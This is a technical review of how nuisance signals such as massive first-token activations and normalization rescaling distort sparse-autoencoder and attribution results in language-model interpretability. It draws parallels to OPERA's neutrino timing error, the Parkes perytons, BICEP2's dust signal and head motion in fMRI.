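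For Qwen-2.5-7B, w₁ is 0.99888, which leaves 0.00112 of the variance outside PC1. FVU_total is 0.00037, meaning the SAE explains 99.96% of the total variance. But dividing 0.00037 by 0.00112 gives 0.33, so the SAE fails to explain a third of the variance outside PC1, a fraction about 890 times as large as FVU_total. An SAE that reproduced PC1 exactly and nothing else would explain 99.89% of the total variance, so all the differences between good and bad SAEs for this layer fall within the last 0.11 percentage points.

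The hidden error is smaller in other models but still substantial. In GPT-2, the SAE explains 99.6% of the variance but misses 14% of the variance outside PC1. In Gemma-2-9B, where PC1 holds 69% of the variance, the SAE explains 93% of the variance but misses 22% of the variance outside PC1. The SAEs do capture real structure beyond PC1. In Qwen, they leave 32% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained on a sample of the training activations, compared with 47% for the better of two simpler methods with the same number of coefficients. "Content" is a loose name for this structure because it is not purely about meaning. With PC1 removed, a linear fit to the activations still predicts between 68% and 95% of the variation in a token's log position.

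### The most important features are the least reproducible

Delisle and Tan also ranked features by importance. They set one feature at a time to zero in the SAE's reconstruction and recorded how much the language model's loss rose. Researchers use rankings like this to decide which features to study, for example when tracing circuits. Delisle and Tan counted a feature as recurring if an SAE trained with another seed had a feature pointing in nearly the same direction (cosine similarity of at least 0.7).

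In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features failed to recur in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random. This is surprising because the data should best determine the features that matter most to the model. Qwen and the three larger Pythia models showed the same pattern, but the two Gemma models did not. In Pythia-1.4B, the result also depended on the layer. At the final layer, where PC1 holds only 11% of the variance, 96% of the top 50 features recurred. The failure is confined to the top of the ranking, and in GPT-2 the 300 most important features recur more often than the average feature.

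SAEs have some dependence on the seed in any case, but PC1 adds a specific reason. Take an activation that consists only of PC1, a vector of length a in the direction v. An SAE can rebuild it with one feature that points along v. It can also use two features,

d₁ = cos θ · v + sin θ · u and d₂ = cos θ · v − sin θ · u,

where u is any direction at right angles to v. If each is active at a / (2 cos θ), the u parts cancel and the sum is exactly a · v. Every choice of u and θ gives a perfect reconstruction. A TopK SAE limits how many features are active but not how strongly, so within its budget of 64 it has no reason to prefer one solution over another, and the random seed decides.

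With θ = 60°, both features are active at strength a. If a second SAE uses a different perpendicular direction in place of u, its features have a cosine similarity of only 0.25 with the first pair, far below the threshold for a match. Zeroing one feature of a pair can also make that feature look essential because its partner is still active, and the partner's perpendicular component is no longer cancelled. The squared error is then a², the same as if both features were zeroed, and three quarters of it lies outside PC1. At θ = 80°, zeroing one feature causes more than eight times the squared error of zeroing both.

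The trained SAEs fit this account. Each contained 38 to 106 "tiles", Delisle and Tan's term for features partly aligned with PC1. Tiles made up about 1% of the active dictionary, and at most 2.6% of them recurred across seeds. In GPT-2, Qwen and two Pythia models, removing only the part of each top feature that lies outside PC1 reproduced 88% to 100% of the damage from removing the whole feature. PC1 is nuisance structure rather than an artifact because the model really contains it, but any particular set of tiles is an artifact of training the SAE.

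The way of measuring importance also contributes. Delisle and Tan tried replacing a feature's activation with a value it takes elsewhere, instead of setting it to zero. With the same SAEs, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 features then recurred. Massive activations are nearly constant, so a replacement value probably leaves most of the cancellation in place. In Pythia-1.4B, though, the share was still only 27.5%.

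### Three repairs

Delisle and Tan's main fix, PC1 bypass, subtracts each activation's PC1 component, trains the SAE on what is left, and adds the component back to the reconstruction. Adding it back is necessary because the model depends on it. Replacing the PC1 component with its average raised Qwen's loss from 2.58 to 8.44.

For an existing SAE, they leave the dictionary unchanged and drop from the ranking every feature whose squared cosine similarity with PC1 is 0.01 or more. This excludes 0.7% to 3.9% of features. The table gives the share of features that recur in another run.

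| Model | PC1's share of variance (%) | All features (%) | Top 50 (%) | Top 50 after exclusion (%) | Top 50 with bypass (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9 | 47.8 | 6.0 | 95.0 | 99.5 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9 | 46.6 | 5.5 | 77.5 | 73.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7 | 66.2 | 39.5 | 90.5 | 94.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2 | 62.9 | 6.0 | 90.0 | 92.0 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5 | 62.4 | 4.0 | 96.0 | 95.5 |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1 | 49.0 | 13.0 | 87.0 | 83.0 |
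| Pythia-70M | 81.9 | 47.0 | 47.5 | 81.5 | 81.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6 | 58.1 | 87.0 | 96.0 | 93.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3 | 58.1 | 92.0 | 92.0 | 94.5 |

The two methods do about equally well on this measure, so an analyst who only needs a trustworthy ranking does not have to retrain anything. Bypass also improves the reconstruction. On tokens with massive activations, the standard SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen use about 63 of their 64 active features to represent PC1, and bypass frees those features to represent other structure. The reconstruction error outside PC1 fell by 33.9% in Qwen but by less than 5% in every other model. Bypass uses one extra number per token, the PC1 component, but almost all of the gain in Qwen remained when Delisle and Tan compensated by reducing the SAE to 63 active features.

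A third repair adds a penalty on the sum of the feature activations to the training objective. This penalises pairs of tiles more than single aligned features. The pair at θ = 60° needs a total activation of 2*a*, while one aligned feature needs only *a*. In GPT-2, the penalty raised the recurring share of the top 50 from 6.4% to 94.9% and left sparsity and reconstruction almost unchanged. However, 73% of the top 50 were still partly aligned with PC1, so the penalty did not remove PC1's influence on the ranking. In another set of GPT-2 runs, the same penalty setting left almost no features active.

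These repairs left much unchanged. Across whole dictionaries, only 44% to 68% of features recurred with bypass, about as many as before, so PC1 accounts for the instability of the top features but not of SAEs as a whole. Between 11% and 28% of the variance outside PC1 also remained unexplained. When Delisle and Tan trained classifiers on 20 selected features for four text-sorting tasks, average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in every model.

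Tests of how well the features can be described gave mixed results. One language model described each of the 100 most important features, and another used the descriptions to predict where the features would be active. With bypass, the prediction score (0.5 is chance) rose from 0.551 to 0.732 in Pythia-1.4B but fell from 0.835 to 0.742 in Llama-3.1-8B. Llama's tiles are active almost only on the BOS token, which probably makes them easy to describe, so part of the drop may not be a meaningful loss.

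Delisle and Tan tested whether features control behaviour by editing five top-ranked features to make a model switch between "is" and "are" when the subject of a sentence changed number. With features from the standard ranking, the edit never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen. With features ranked using bypass, it worked in 7.1%, 37.5% and 2.0% of cases, respectively. In Gemma-2-2B, it worked in about 64% of cases with or without bypass. Bypass therefore makes such experiments possible in some models, but most edits still fail in the three models where it helped.

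Whitening is an older way to keep one direction from dominating. It rescales the activations so that all principal directions have roughly equal variance, and the analyst reverses the scaling after reconstruction. In Qwen, with 64 coefficients in total, whitening cut the error outside PC1 by 39.4% and bypass by 37.6%. But whitening gives errors along PC1 no more weight than errors in any other direction, and the total error rose to 2.4 times that of the standard SAE, whereas bypass reduced it. The language model's loss was nearly the same with either method in Qwen, but in GPT-2 whitening increased the loss compared with the standard SAE. Bypass is the safer choice when the reconstruction has to go back into the model.

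### Released dictionaries

Few researchers train their own SAEs, so it matters whether the public ones have the same problem. Delisle and Tan divided the error outside PC1 by the total error, so a ratio of 1 means PC1 hides no error. The median ratio was between 1.02 and 1.05 for Llama Scope, Google's Gemma Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, but 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2. OpenAI's SAEs have a low ratio because they normalize each activation first. For one of them, the ratio is 1.03 on normalized activations and 10.9 on the original ones.

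Qwen Scope, a set of SAEs for Qwen3-8B, had a median ratio of 98.8. Its developers had removed extremely long activation vectors from the training data. When Delisle and Tan also removed them from the test data (about 0.8% of tokens), the ratio fell to about 1.03 at early and middle layers. On the full test data, one SAE's error outside PC1 was 178 times the variance it was supposed to explain. These SAEs work on the kinds of tokens they were trained on, but an analyst who runs one on every token, including the first, will get meaningless features at a few positions.

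The length of the test passages also changes the score. A released SAE for Pythia-160M explained 97.6% of the variance on passages of 128 tokens and 88.1% on passages of 2,049 tokens, although its error outside PC1 was slightly lower on the longer passages (17.8% compared with 19.4%). First tokens make up a smaller share of longer passages, so PC1's share of the variance fell from 88% to 33% and the error outside PC1 had more effect on the score. Variance-explained scores from two studies are comparable only if the studies used passages of similar length.

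Feature labels can be wrong even when the ratio is low. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) describes a feature in Llama Scope, one of the dictionaries that do well on this measure. The feature's automatic label was "references to coffee", but it was active on the letters "coff", including those in "coffin".

### Which tokens to leave out

Leaving out the first position is the simplest precaution, and it sometimes works very well. Delisle and Tan recomputed PC1 on different sets of tokens from passages of up to 128 tokens.

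| Model | PC1's share, all tokens (%) | Without the first position (%) | Also without special tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no BOS added | 98.2 | 91.3 | 91.3 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7 | 91.6 | 91.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5 | 66.7 | 14.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B, no BOS added | 8.8 | 8.7 | 8.7 |

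In GPT-2 and in Llama with BOS, the large signals are almost entirely on the first token. Excluding that token when ranking GPT-2's features raised the share of recurring features in the top 50 from 5.5% to 70%, with the same SAEs. In Qwen and Pythia, ordinary tokens later in the text also carry large signals, and excluding special tokens makes no difference. The same is true of Llama without BOS, so an exclusion rule that works for a model in one set-up can fail for the same model in another.

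The Gemma result probably comes from how the software pads texts. Programs that process several texts at once pad the shorter ones, and if the padding goes on the left, those texts start with padding and BOS comes later. Deleting "position zero" would then leave BOS in most of the texts. Measuring PC1's share again after the exclusion would quickly reveal the mistake.

An analyst can also report results with and without the suspect signals. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) predicts how the average vector of each vocabulary entry changes from layer to layer. Adler and colleagues subtract the mean before computing any metric and keep the rogue dimensions in their main results. When they left those dimensions out in a separate analysis, the predictions improved, so the method's accuracy does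 not come from the rogue dimensions.

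## How does normalization distort estimates of what a component does?

Normalization can distort a result even at ordinary tokens, which carry no massive activations. Every component adds its output to the residual stream, and the model divides this sum by a measure of the sum's size before computing the logits. A component that changes the size therefore also changes how much every other component contributes to the logits. Without the division, the components' contributions to each logit would simply add.

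LayerNorm, the version in GPT-2, turns a vector x with H entries into

LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ) / σ + β,

where μ is the mean of the entries, σ = √( Σ (x_i − μ)² / H + ε ), γ and β are learned vectors, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. RMSNorm does not subtract the mean and usually has no β:

RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x / √( Σ x_i² / H + ε ).

Most of normalization is harmless. If the next layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, then W(γ ⊙ z + β) equals (W · diag(γ)) z + Wβ, so software can absorb γ and β into the next layer's weights. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) calls this step "folding". Subtracting the mean is also linear, so software can fold it too. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) points out that the division by σ can't be folded, because σ depends on the whole vector and differs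 from token to token.

### Attribution and direct effect

Direct logit attribution avoids the problem by treating σ as a constant. The analyst records σ during a normal run, divides one component's output by it, and multiplies the result by the unembedding, the matrix that converts the final vector into logits. Let r be the final residual stream, c the component's output and w the row of the unembedding for one token. After folding,

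attribution = w · c / σ(r).

The direct effect is the change in the logit when the analyst subtracts the component from the final vector and the model recomputes the scale:

direct effect = w · r / σ(r) − w · (r − c) / σ(r − c).

A two-dimensional example with RMSNorm shows how much a component's attribution can differ from its direct effect. The final vector is (3, 4), the component wrote (3, 0), and the logit is the second entry of the normalized vector. The component wrote nothing along the second axis, so its attribution is 0. With the component in place, σ is √(25/2) ≈ 3.54 and the logit is 4 / 3.54 ≈ 1.13. Without it, the vector is (0, 4), σ falls to 2.83 and the logit rises to 1.41. The component's direct effect is therefore about −0.28, a reduction of one fifth.

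Subtracting one definition from the other gives the general error:

direct effect − attribution = [1/σ(r) − 1/σ(r − c)] · w · (r − c).

The last factor is what all the *other* components contribute, so a component that adds little to a large logit can have an error bigger than its own contribution.

### How large the error is in GPT-2

Baroni and colleagues computed both quantities for every attention head in GPT-2 Small, using the logit of the correct next token in 1,000 passages of 512 tokens. The average gap was 49% of the average size of the direct effect, with a 95% confidence interval from 30% to 66%. In their version of the model without LayerNorm, the gap was 0%.

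The zero gap follows from the algebra, since the two definitions coincide when σ is constant. A control model that had the same amount of fine-tuning but kept LayerNorm is a more informative comparison. Its gap was 58%, so the extra training did not reduce the error. The percentage also depends on what the analyst measures. Many circuit studies use the difference between two logits, such as those for "John" and "Mary". The error then scales with how much the other components contribute to that difference, which may be much less than the full logit.

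To remove LayerNorm, Baroni and colleagues replaced σ with its average over many tokens. They changed one normalization step at a time and fine-tuned the model after each change, because replacing every step at once damaged the model too much for fine-tuning to recover it. The table gives the resulting loss on The Pile, a collection of mixed texts, excluding passages with tokens that never occur in the fine-tuning data.

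| Model | Original | Ordinary fine-tuning | LayerNorm removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

Here too, the control separates the effect of fine-tuning from the effect of removing LayerNorm. In GPT-2 Large, fine-tuning alone accounts for 0.073 of the total increase of 0.081. In GPT-2 Small, removing LayerNorm accounts for most of the increase (0.065 of 0.086). Longer fine-tuning did not close the gap to the control models.

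On the unfiltered Pile, the average loss of GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm was 130.2, compared with 2.4 for the original. The median loss barely changed (1.09 compared with 1.01), so the higher average comes from a few passages where the model makes extremely confident but wrong predictions.

Removing LayerNorm makes attributions exact, but it also changes the model, and the change is especially clear at the first token. In GPT-2 Medium, the length of the first token's vector normally jumps from about 500 to 3,600 in layer 3. Without LayerNorm, it stays between roughly 300 and 500. The sink rate falls much less, from 55.3% to 45.3%. This fits the training runs by Sun and colleagues, in which massive activations could shrink while sinks remained. Baroni and colleagues added a training penalty to encourage similar vector lengths at all positions, but they saw the same change without it.

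### Gradient estimates

Activation patching needs a separate run for each activation that the experimenter replaces. Attribution patching estimates all the results at once by multiplying the change in each activation by a gradient, the rate at which the output responds to a very small change in that activation. Normalization seemed a likely cause of errors in these estimates because it discards a vector's length. The gradient in the direction of the residual stream vector is therefore zero, however large the change in that direction.

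Baroni and colleagues tested this on 480 prompts of the John-and-Mary type, patching the residual stream before each layer. Removing LayerNorm did not reduce the error. Averaged over layers, the total error was 0.026 higher than in the fine-tuned control, a negligible difference next to the standard deviation of 0.082 between layers. They conclude that other nonlinear parts of the model probably cause the errors.

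*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) identifies the attention softmax as one possible source of distortion. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between two tokens with identical value vectors. If one match score is suppressed, softmax moves the weight to the other token and the output stays the same. The gradient for each score is therefore zero, although suppressing both would change the output.

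Yet Edin and colleagues also found that holding σ constant while computing gradients usually helps. Their method combines this with two other corrections to rank a prompt's words by importance. They score the ranking by how much the prediction degrades when they delete the top words (comprehensiveness, where higher is better) and when they keep only those words (sufficiency, where lower is better). For LLaMA-3.2 1B on a set of yes/no questions, letting σ vary cut comprehensiveness from 0.69 to 0.36 and worsened sufficiency from 0.22 to 0.57. Qwen-2.5 3B was an exception, as letting σ vary improved its comprehensiveness on five of six datasets, although it worsened sufficiency on five of six.

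The two results are compatible because the tests differ. Baroni and colleagues tested how well a gradient predicts the effect of one patch at a time, while Edin and colleagues removed many words together. When several inputs change at once, a gradient that includes the rescaling each one causes separately can underestimate the effects of all of them.

### Self-repair or rescaling?

Ablating an attention head often lowers the correct logit by less than the head's attribution. Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied this effect, called self-repair, in several model families in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. (They use "direct effect" for what Baroni and colleagues call attribution.) Some self-repair comes from later components that respond to the ablation. For example, a neuron that normally cancels part of a head's output has less to cancel once the head is gone. But they also found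 self-repair in the last layer of Pythia-1B, where the attention and feed-forward blocks run in parallel, so only the final normalization comes after them.

Let σ be the scale before the ablation and σ′ the scale after it. If the ablation removes the head's whole attribution and nothing else responds, then

change in logit = (σ/σ′ − 1) · logit − (σ/σ′) · attribution.

If a logit is 15, a head's attribution is 0.5, and ablating the head makes σ/σ′ equal to 1.02, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. More than half of the expected loss of 0.5 seems to have been repaired, although no other component compensated. If the ratio is 1.04, the logit changes by 0.60 − 0.52 = +0.08, so removing a helpful head appears to improve the prediction.

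The ratio tends to exceed 1 because a head that strongly boosts the correct token usually writes in the same direction as other components, so removing it shortens the vector. Rushing and Nanda measured this for a last-layer head in Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where its attribution was highest. The ratio was above 1 on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, 99% when they replaced it with its average output, and 100% when they set it to zero. For another head in that layer, zeroing the output sometimes raised the correct logit even though the head had been contributing positively to it.

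Across many layers and models, rescaling offset around 30% of a head's attribution on average. The figure is rough because Rushing and Nanda had to cap each token's percentage between 0 and 100 to keep extreme values from dominating the average. This offset is an artifact of ablation, and it can make a model appear to have backup components.

Some models do contain backup parts. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined the heads in GPT-2 small that write the right name in the John-and-Mary task. Three main heads contribute 2.52 to the logit difference, but zeroing all three lowers it only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight heads previously identified as backups increase their contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. The combined contribution of the other 133 heads rises from −0.77 to +0.39, so the known backups supply only about half of the compensation.

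Rescaling at the final step multiplies every contribution by the same factor, so it can't triple one and reverse the sign of another. Rescaling in earlier layers could still change what later heads write. To rule this out, Gong and colleagues recorded σ for every LayerNorm in a normal run and forced the ablated model to use those values, which is called freezing the scale.

Their method ranks heads by how much the effect of ablating them grows once the main heads are gone. With the scale free to change, a randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time. Freezing the scale raised this to 98.3%. The backups kept 81% of their growth, while the average growth of the other heads fell from about zero to slightly below zero. Rescaling therefore added some background growth but did not create the backups. In a separate test, Gong and colleagues zeroed the main heads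 and held the eight backups at their normal output. The logit difference dropped by a further 0.57, which confirms that the backups do part of the repair in this circuit.

### What freezing can hide

Freezing the scale is a fair correction when measuring which tokens a component's output makes more likely, or which other components respond to its removal. Rushing and Nanda recommend either freezing the scale or avoiding zero ablation, because zeroing can produce vectors unlike any that occur in normal use.

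Freezing the normalization scale is the wrong choice for predicting what will happen if someone deletes the component. A model recomputes its scale when it runs without a head, so a developer who plans to remove a head to suppress a behaviour needs the result with the scale free to change. Freezing also fails when the scale itself has a function in the model's computation.

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes such a case. Some neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small have large output weights but hardly affect any logit directly. The vector has 768 dimensions, and these neurons write almost entirely to about a dozen directions that the unembedding maps to nearly zero. The component (3, 0) in the two-dimensional example works in the same way. Suppose one token's logit is the second normalized entry and a rival's is the negative of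 that entry. Removing the component raises the favoured token's probability from about 91% to 94%, so the component lowers the model's confidence without changing which token is more likely.

Stolfo and colleagues call these entropy neurons, after the measure of how spread out the predicted probabilities are. They replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in loss, once with the scale frozen and once with it recomputed. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two measurements did not differ significantly. For six entropy neurons, the change in loss was much smaller with the scale frozen, in some cases a small fraction of the change with it recomputed. An analyst who relied on attribution would have dismissed these neurons as unimportant. Stolfo and colleagues found similar neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. When the model is about to predict another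 repetition of a repeated passage, the neurons lower its confidence, which limits the loss if the repetition stops.

In GPT-2 Medium, Baroni and colleagues found three entropy neurons whose ablation raised the loss. After they removed LayerNorm, ablating the same neurons had no effect. The model also became overconfident. The average entropy of its predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy rose to 0.034. The paper prints the original gap as 0.0019, but its confidence interval suggests a value near 0.019. Ordinary fine-tuning also weakened the neurons, and Baroni and colleagues suspect that the overconfidence has causes other than the neurons' loss of function.

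These neurons adjust next-token probabilities. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) notes that evidence about them does not explain how a model comes to represent its own confidence while it writes an answer. An audit of whether a model's stated confidence is honest would therefore need other evidence.

Comparing the frozen and recomputed results avoids having to choose between them in advance. Stolfo and colleagues use

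1 − (effect with frozen scale) / (effect with recomputed scale)

as the share of a neuron's effect that passes through normalization. A value near zero means that attribution is adequate, and a value near one means that it misses almost everything the neuron does.

### Conclusions that survive

A large numerical error does not always make an explanation wrong. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next two digits should be above 32. They found the most important neurons in one feed-forward block by patching each neuron's direct path to the logits. They then multiplied each important neuron's output by the unembedding, without normalization, to see which years' logits it raises or lowers.

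To check this shortcut, they changed the start year to one ending in "01" along a single path from a neuron to the logits, and let the model normalize as usual in both runs. For each of the top three neurons, and for the top ten taken together, the pattern of raised and lowered years was essentially the same, and only the magnitudes differed.

The formula for the error suggests why. Rescaling adds a multiple of the logit pattern produced by all the other components. If that multiple is small compared with the neuron's own contribution, the neuron's pattern remains visible. Hanna and colleagues also replaced activations with those from a similar sentence, which probably changes the vector's length less than setting them to zero would.

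Findings about which components belong to a circuit are often robust too. Rushing and Nanda argue that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they still rank highest even with a sizeable error. Findings about components near the cutoff are less reliable, because the amount of self-repair varies from head to head.

Effect sizes are less likely than qualitative patterns to carry over from models without normalization to models with it. *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) compares small transformers trained on arithmetic with and without RMSNorm. The qualitative patterns were the same, but the differences between designs were smaller in the models with RMSNorm. Researchers often train small models without normalization because these models are easier to analyze, so the differences reported may be larger than those in the normalized models people use.

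## How are nuisance signals traced and subtracted, and what does subtraction cost?

Leaving out the first token, bypassing PC1 and freezing the normalization scale each remove part of a result. Each correction is only as reliable as the evidence for where the unwanted signal comes from. Physicists and neuroimagers have faced this problem for decades. Three cases from physics show which checks find the source of an unwanted signal and which checks pass even though the signal is present.

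### OPERA's early neutrinos

In September 2011, physicists on the OPERA experiment, in a laboratory under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, reported that neutrinos from CERN, 730 km away, had arrived about 60 nanoseconds earlier than light would have. Light covers that distance in about 2.4 milliseconds. The travel time was the difference between two clock readings, and the underground clock received its time signal from the surface through 8.3 km of optical fibre. An unrecorded delay in the fibre would set the underground clock behind and make every neutrino seem early.

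The corrected version of *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011) describes two faults. The team had measured the fibre delay in 2006 and 2007 by different methods, and both gave 40,996 nanoseconds. When they measured it again in December 2011, they got about 73 nanoseconds more. A badly connected cable was letting less light through, so the electrical signal at the receiver rose more slowly and reached the trigger threshold late. After they reconnected the cable, the delay returned to its old value. The second fault was an oscillator that ran 0.124 parts per million too fast, which made some arrival times up to 74 nanoseconds too late and partly hid the first error. With both faults corrected, the neutrinos arrived 6.5 nanoseconds earlier than light would have, which is consistent with the speed of light given a statistical uncertainty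 of 7.4 nanoseconds and a systematic uncertainty of about 8.

Several reasonable checks could not have found the loose connector. Adam and colleagues compared day with night, summer with spring and autumn, and strong with weak beams, and found no significant differences. Such comparisons reveal errors that vary, but the connector delayed every event by nearly the same amount for more than three years. CERN normally sent protons in pulses of 10,500 nanoseconds, and the team matched the neutrinos to the pulse shape statistically. For a special run in the autumn of 2011, CERN sent bunches of about 3 nanoseconds, so that each neutrino could have come from only one bunch. The run ruled out a mistake in the statistical matching, but it could not reveal the connector's delay because it used the same fibre and clock.

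Repeating the calibration exposed the fault, and an independent detector, LVD, confirmed it. Some cosmic-ray muons pass almost horizontally through OPERA and then through LVD, about 160 metres away. The time difference between the two detectors jumped in August 2008 and jumped back in December 2011. The 73 ± 9 nanosecond jump matched the fibre error, and its dates showed which data were affected.

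A wrong setting in an interpretability pipeline can behave like the loose connector. If the software always omits the BOS token, the results will agree across prompts, random seeds and repeated runs. A second pipeline written by someone else is more likely to reveal the omission.

### The microwave ovens at Parkes

The Parkes radio telescope in Australia had recorded brief signals called perytons since 1998. Radio pulses from distant sources reach Earth later at low frequencies than at high ones, because thin plasma in space slows the low frequencies more. The dispersion measure describes the size of this delay. Perytons showed a similar delay, and many had dispersion measures near 400 in the usual units. FRB 010724, the first known fast radio burst, had a value of 375, so some astronomers doubted that the burst came from space.

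In *Identifying the source of perytons at the Parkes radio telescope*, Petroff, Keane and colleagues (2015) traced the signals with a second instrument. A monitor installed at the site in December 2014 recorded radio interference over a much wider band than the telescope did. In one week of January 2015, the telescope detected three perytons at about 1.4 GHz, and each time the monitor detected emission at 2.3 to 2.5 GHz, a band that microwave ovens use. An identical monitor 400 km away recorded such emission during only one of the three events, which pointed to a local source.

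The monitor also recorded several hundred bursts in that band without a peryton, so the coincidence did not yet explain how an oven could produce one. In the first test, the team let the site's ovens run until the ovens switched themselves off. The team recorded one peryton, but someone had been using another oven at the time. A second test produced none. In the third test, they stopped an oven by opening its door, and three perytons appeared at exactly those moments. Opening the door produces a peryton only about half the time. If the team had given up after two tests, they might have wrongly ruled out the ovens.

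Knowing the source also let astronomers defend FRB 010724 as a real fast radio burst. When it arrived, at 5:50 in the morning, the telescope's dish blocked the path from the oven that produces perytons with dispersion measures near 400. The visitors' centre oven had a clear path, but its perytons have dispersion measures near 200, and the building was closed at that hour. The burst was also bright in only three of the receiver's 13 beams, whereas perytons appear in all of them. Filtering out every signal with a peryton's dispersion measure would have discarded this burst too.

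### BICEP2: a real signal from the wrong source

BICEP2, a telescope at the South Pole, measured the polarization of the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light in the universe. Many theories of the early universe include a period of extremely rapid expansion called inflation. Gravitational waves from inflation would have left a faint swirling pattern, known as B-modes, in this polarization. In *Detection of B-Mode Polarization at Degree Angular Scales by BICEP2*, Ade, Aikin and colleagues (2014) reported such a pattern at more than five standard deviations above expectation. They estimated r, the strength of gravitational waves relative to density variations, at 0.20.

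They had tested the instrument thoroughly. In a null test, the analyst splits the data in two, makes a map from each half and subtracts one map from the other. If s is the signal from the sky and n₁ and n₂ are the errors in the halves, then

[(s + n₁) − (s + n₂)] / 2 = (n₁ − n₂) / 2.

Subtracting one half of the data from the other cancels the sky signal and leaves any instrument error that differs between the halves. The BICEP2 team split the data in 14 ways, for example by scan direction, observing date, detector group and the position of the moon. The B-mode maps passed all 14 tests. *BICEP2 / Keck Array V* (2015) confirmed the signal at more than five standard deviations with newer receivers.

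But s includes everything in the sky. Dust grains in our galaxy line up with its magnetic field and also emit polarized light, which cancels in a null test just as the cosmic signal does. Ade and colleagues had no map of polarized dust. Their models predicted a dust signal five to ten times weaker than the signal they measured, but they acknowledged that the models were too uncertain to exclude dust as the whole explanation. Only one of their comparisons with other frequencies tested for dust, and it disfavoured dust by 1.7 standard deviations, which is weak evidence.

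A second frequency settled the matter. Ade, Aghanim and colleagues (2015), in *A Joint Analysis of BICEP2/Keck Array and Planck Data*, combined the South Pole maps, made at 150 GHz, with maps from the Planck satellite at 353 GHz and other frequencies. In the units they used, the cosmic signal is equally strong at both of these frequencies, but dust is about 25 times brighter at 353 GHz. Let C be the power of the cosmic signal at 150 GHz and D the power of the dust. If the two are unrelated and noise is left aside,

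power at 150 GHz = C + D,

shared power of the 150 and 353 GHz maps = C + 25D.

If the first measurement is 1 and the second is 13, then D = 12/24 = 0.5, so half of the original signal is dust. Repeating the 150 GHz measurement would only have confirmed the total. The real analysis also had to allow for noise, the bending of light by matter, and uncertainty in the factor of 25, which came from measurements of other parts of the sky. Before comparing the maps, the team passed the Planck data through the same filters as the BICEP2 data.

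The analysis found strong evidence for dust but no significant evidence for gravitational waves, with an upper limit of 0.12 on r. B-modes from the bending of light were still detected at seven standard deviations after the correction.

Unlike OPERA's early neutrinos, which were an artifact of the apparatus, the BICEP2 signal was real, but researchers misidentified its source. Replication could not correct that mistake. A direction in a language model can also recur across seeds, prompt sets and laboratories and still represent position or text length instead of deception. To tell these apart, an analyst needs an equivalent of the 353 GHz dust map, such as a set of texts that vary widely in length but not in honesty.

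### Head motion in brain scans

Functional MRI tracks blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity, in thousands of small volumes of the brain. Researchers call two regions functionally connected if their signals rise and fall together. When the head moves even a fraction of a millimetre, each volume covers slightly different tissue and the magnetic field changes, so many signals shift at once. Motion typically makes connections between neighbouring regions look stronger and those between distant regions look weaker. Because children usually move more than adults, a study could report that long-distance connections strengthen with age even if only the amount of movement had changed.

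To correct for motion, analysts usually start by using software to align every image, or frame, with a reference image. This gives six numbers per frame, three for shifts and three for rotations. A common summary, framewise displacement, adds up the absolute changes in all six from one frame to the next, with rotations converted to distances on a sphere of radius 50 mm. A rotation of 0.1 degrees adds about 0.09 mm. Analysts then use regression to predict each region's signal from the six numbers, and subtract the prediction. Many also discard frames whose framewise displacement exceeds a threshold, often 0.2 mm.

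Neither step fully removes the effects of motion. Regression assumes a simple relation between motion and signal, but the disturbance can last for seconds and need not be proportional to the movement. Discarding frames leaves less data, especially for restless participants. If a study excludes people with too few usable frames, it may lose many of the children or patients it set out to examine.

A little remaining motion can create a false link between brain and behaviour. Suppose that motion correlates at 0.3 with a trait such as inattention and also at 0.3 with the measured strength of a brain connection. Even if nothing else links the trait to the connection, they will correlate at 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. In a study of 10,000 people the standard error is about 0.01, so this false link would be nine standard errors from zero. A larger sample reduces random noise but not this bias. When the two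 correlations with motion have opposite signs, the same bias can hide a real link.

### The dispute over the global signal

Breathing, motion and changes in the scanner affect the measured signal across the whole brain at once. Global signal regression therefore averages the signal over the brain and subtracts the part of each region's signal that this average predicts. The method removes noise that other corrections leave behind, but the average also contains neural activity, so subtracting it can remove some of that activity too.

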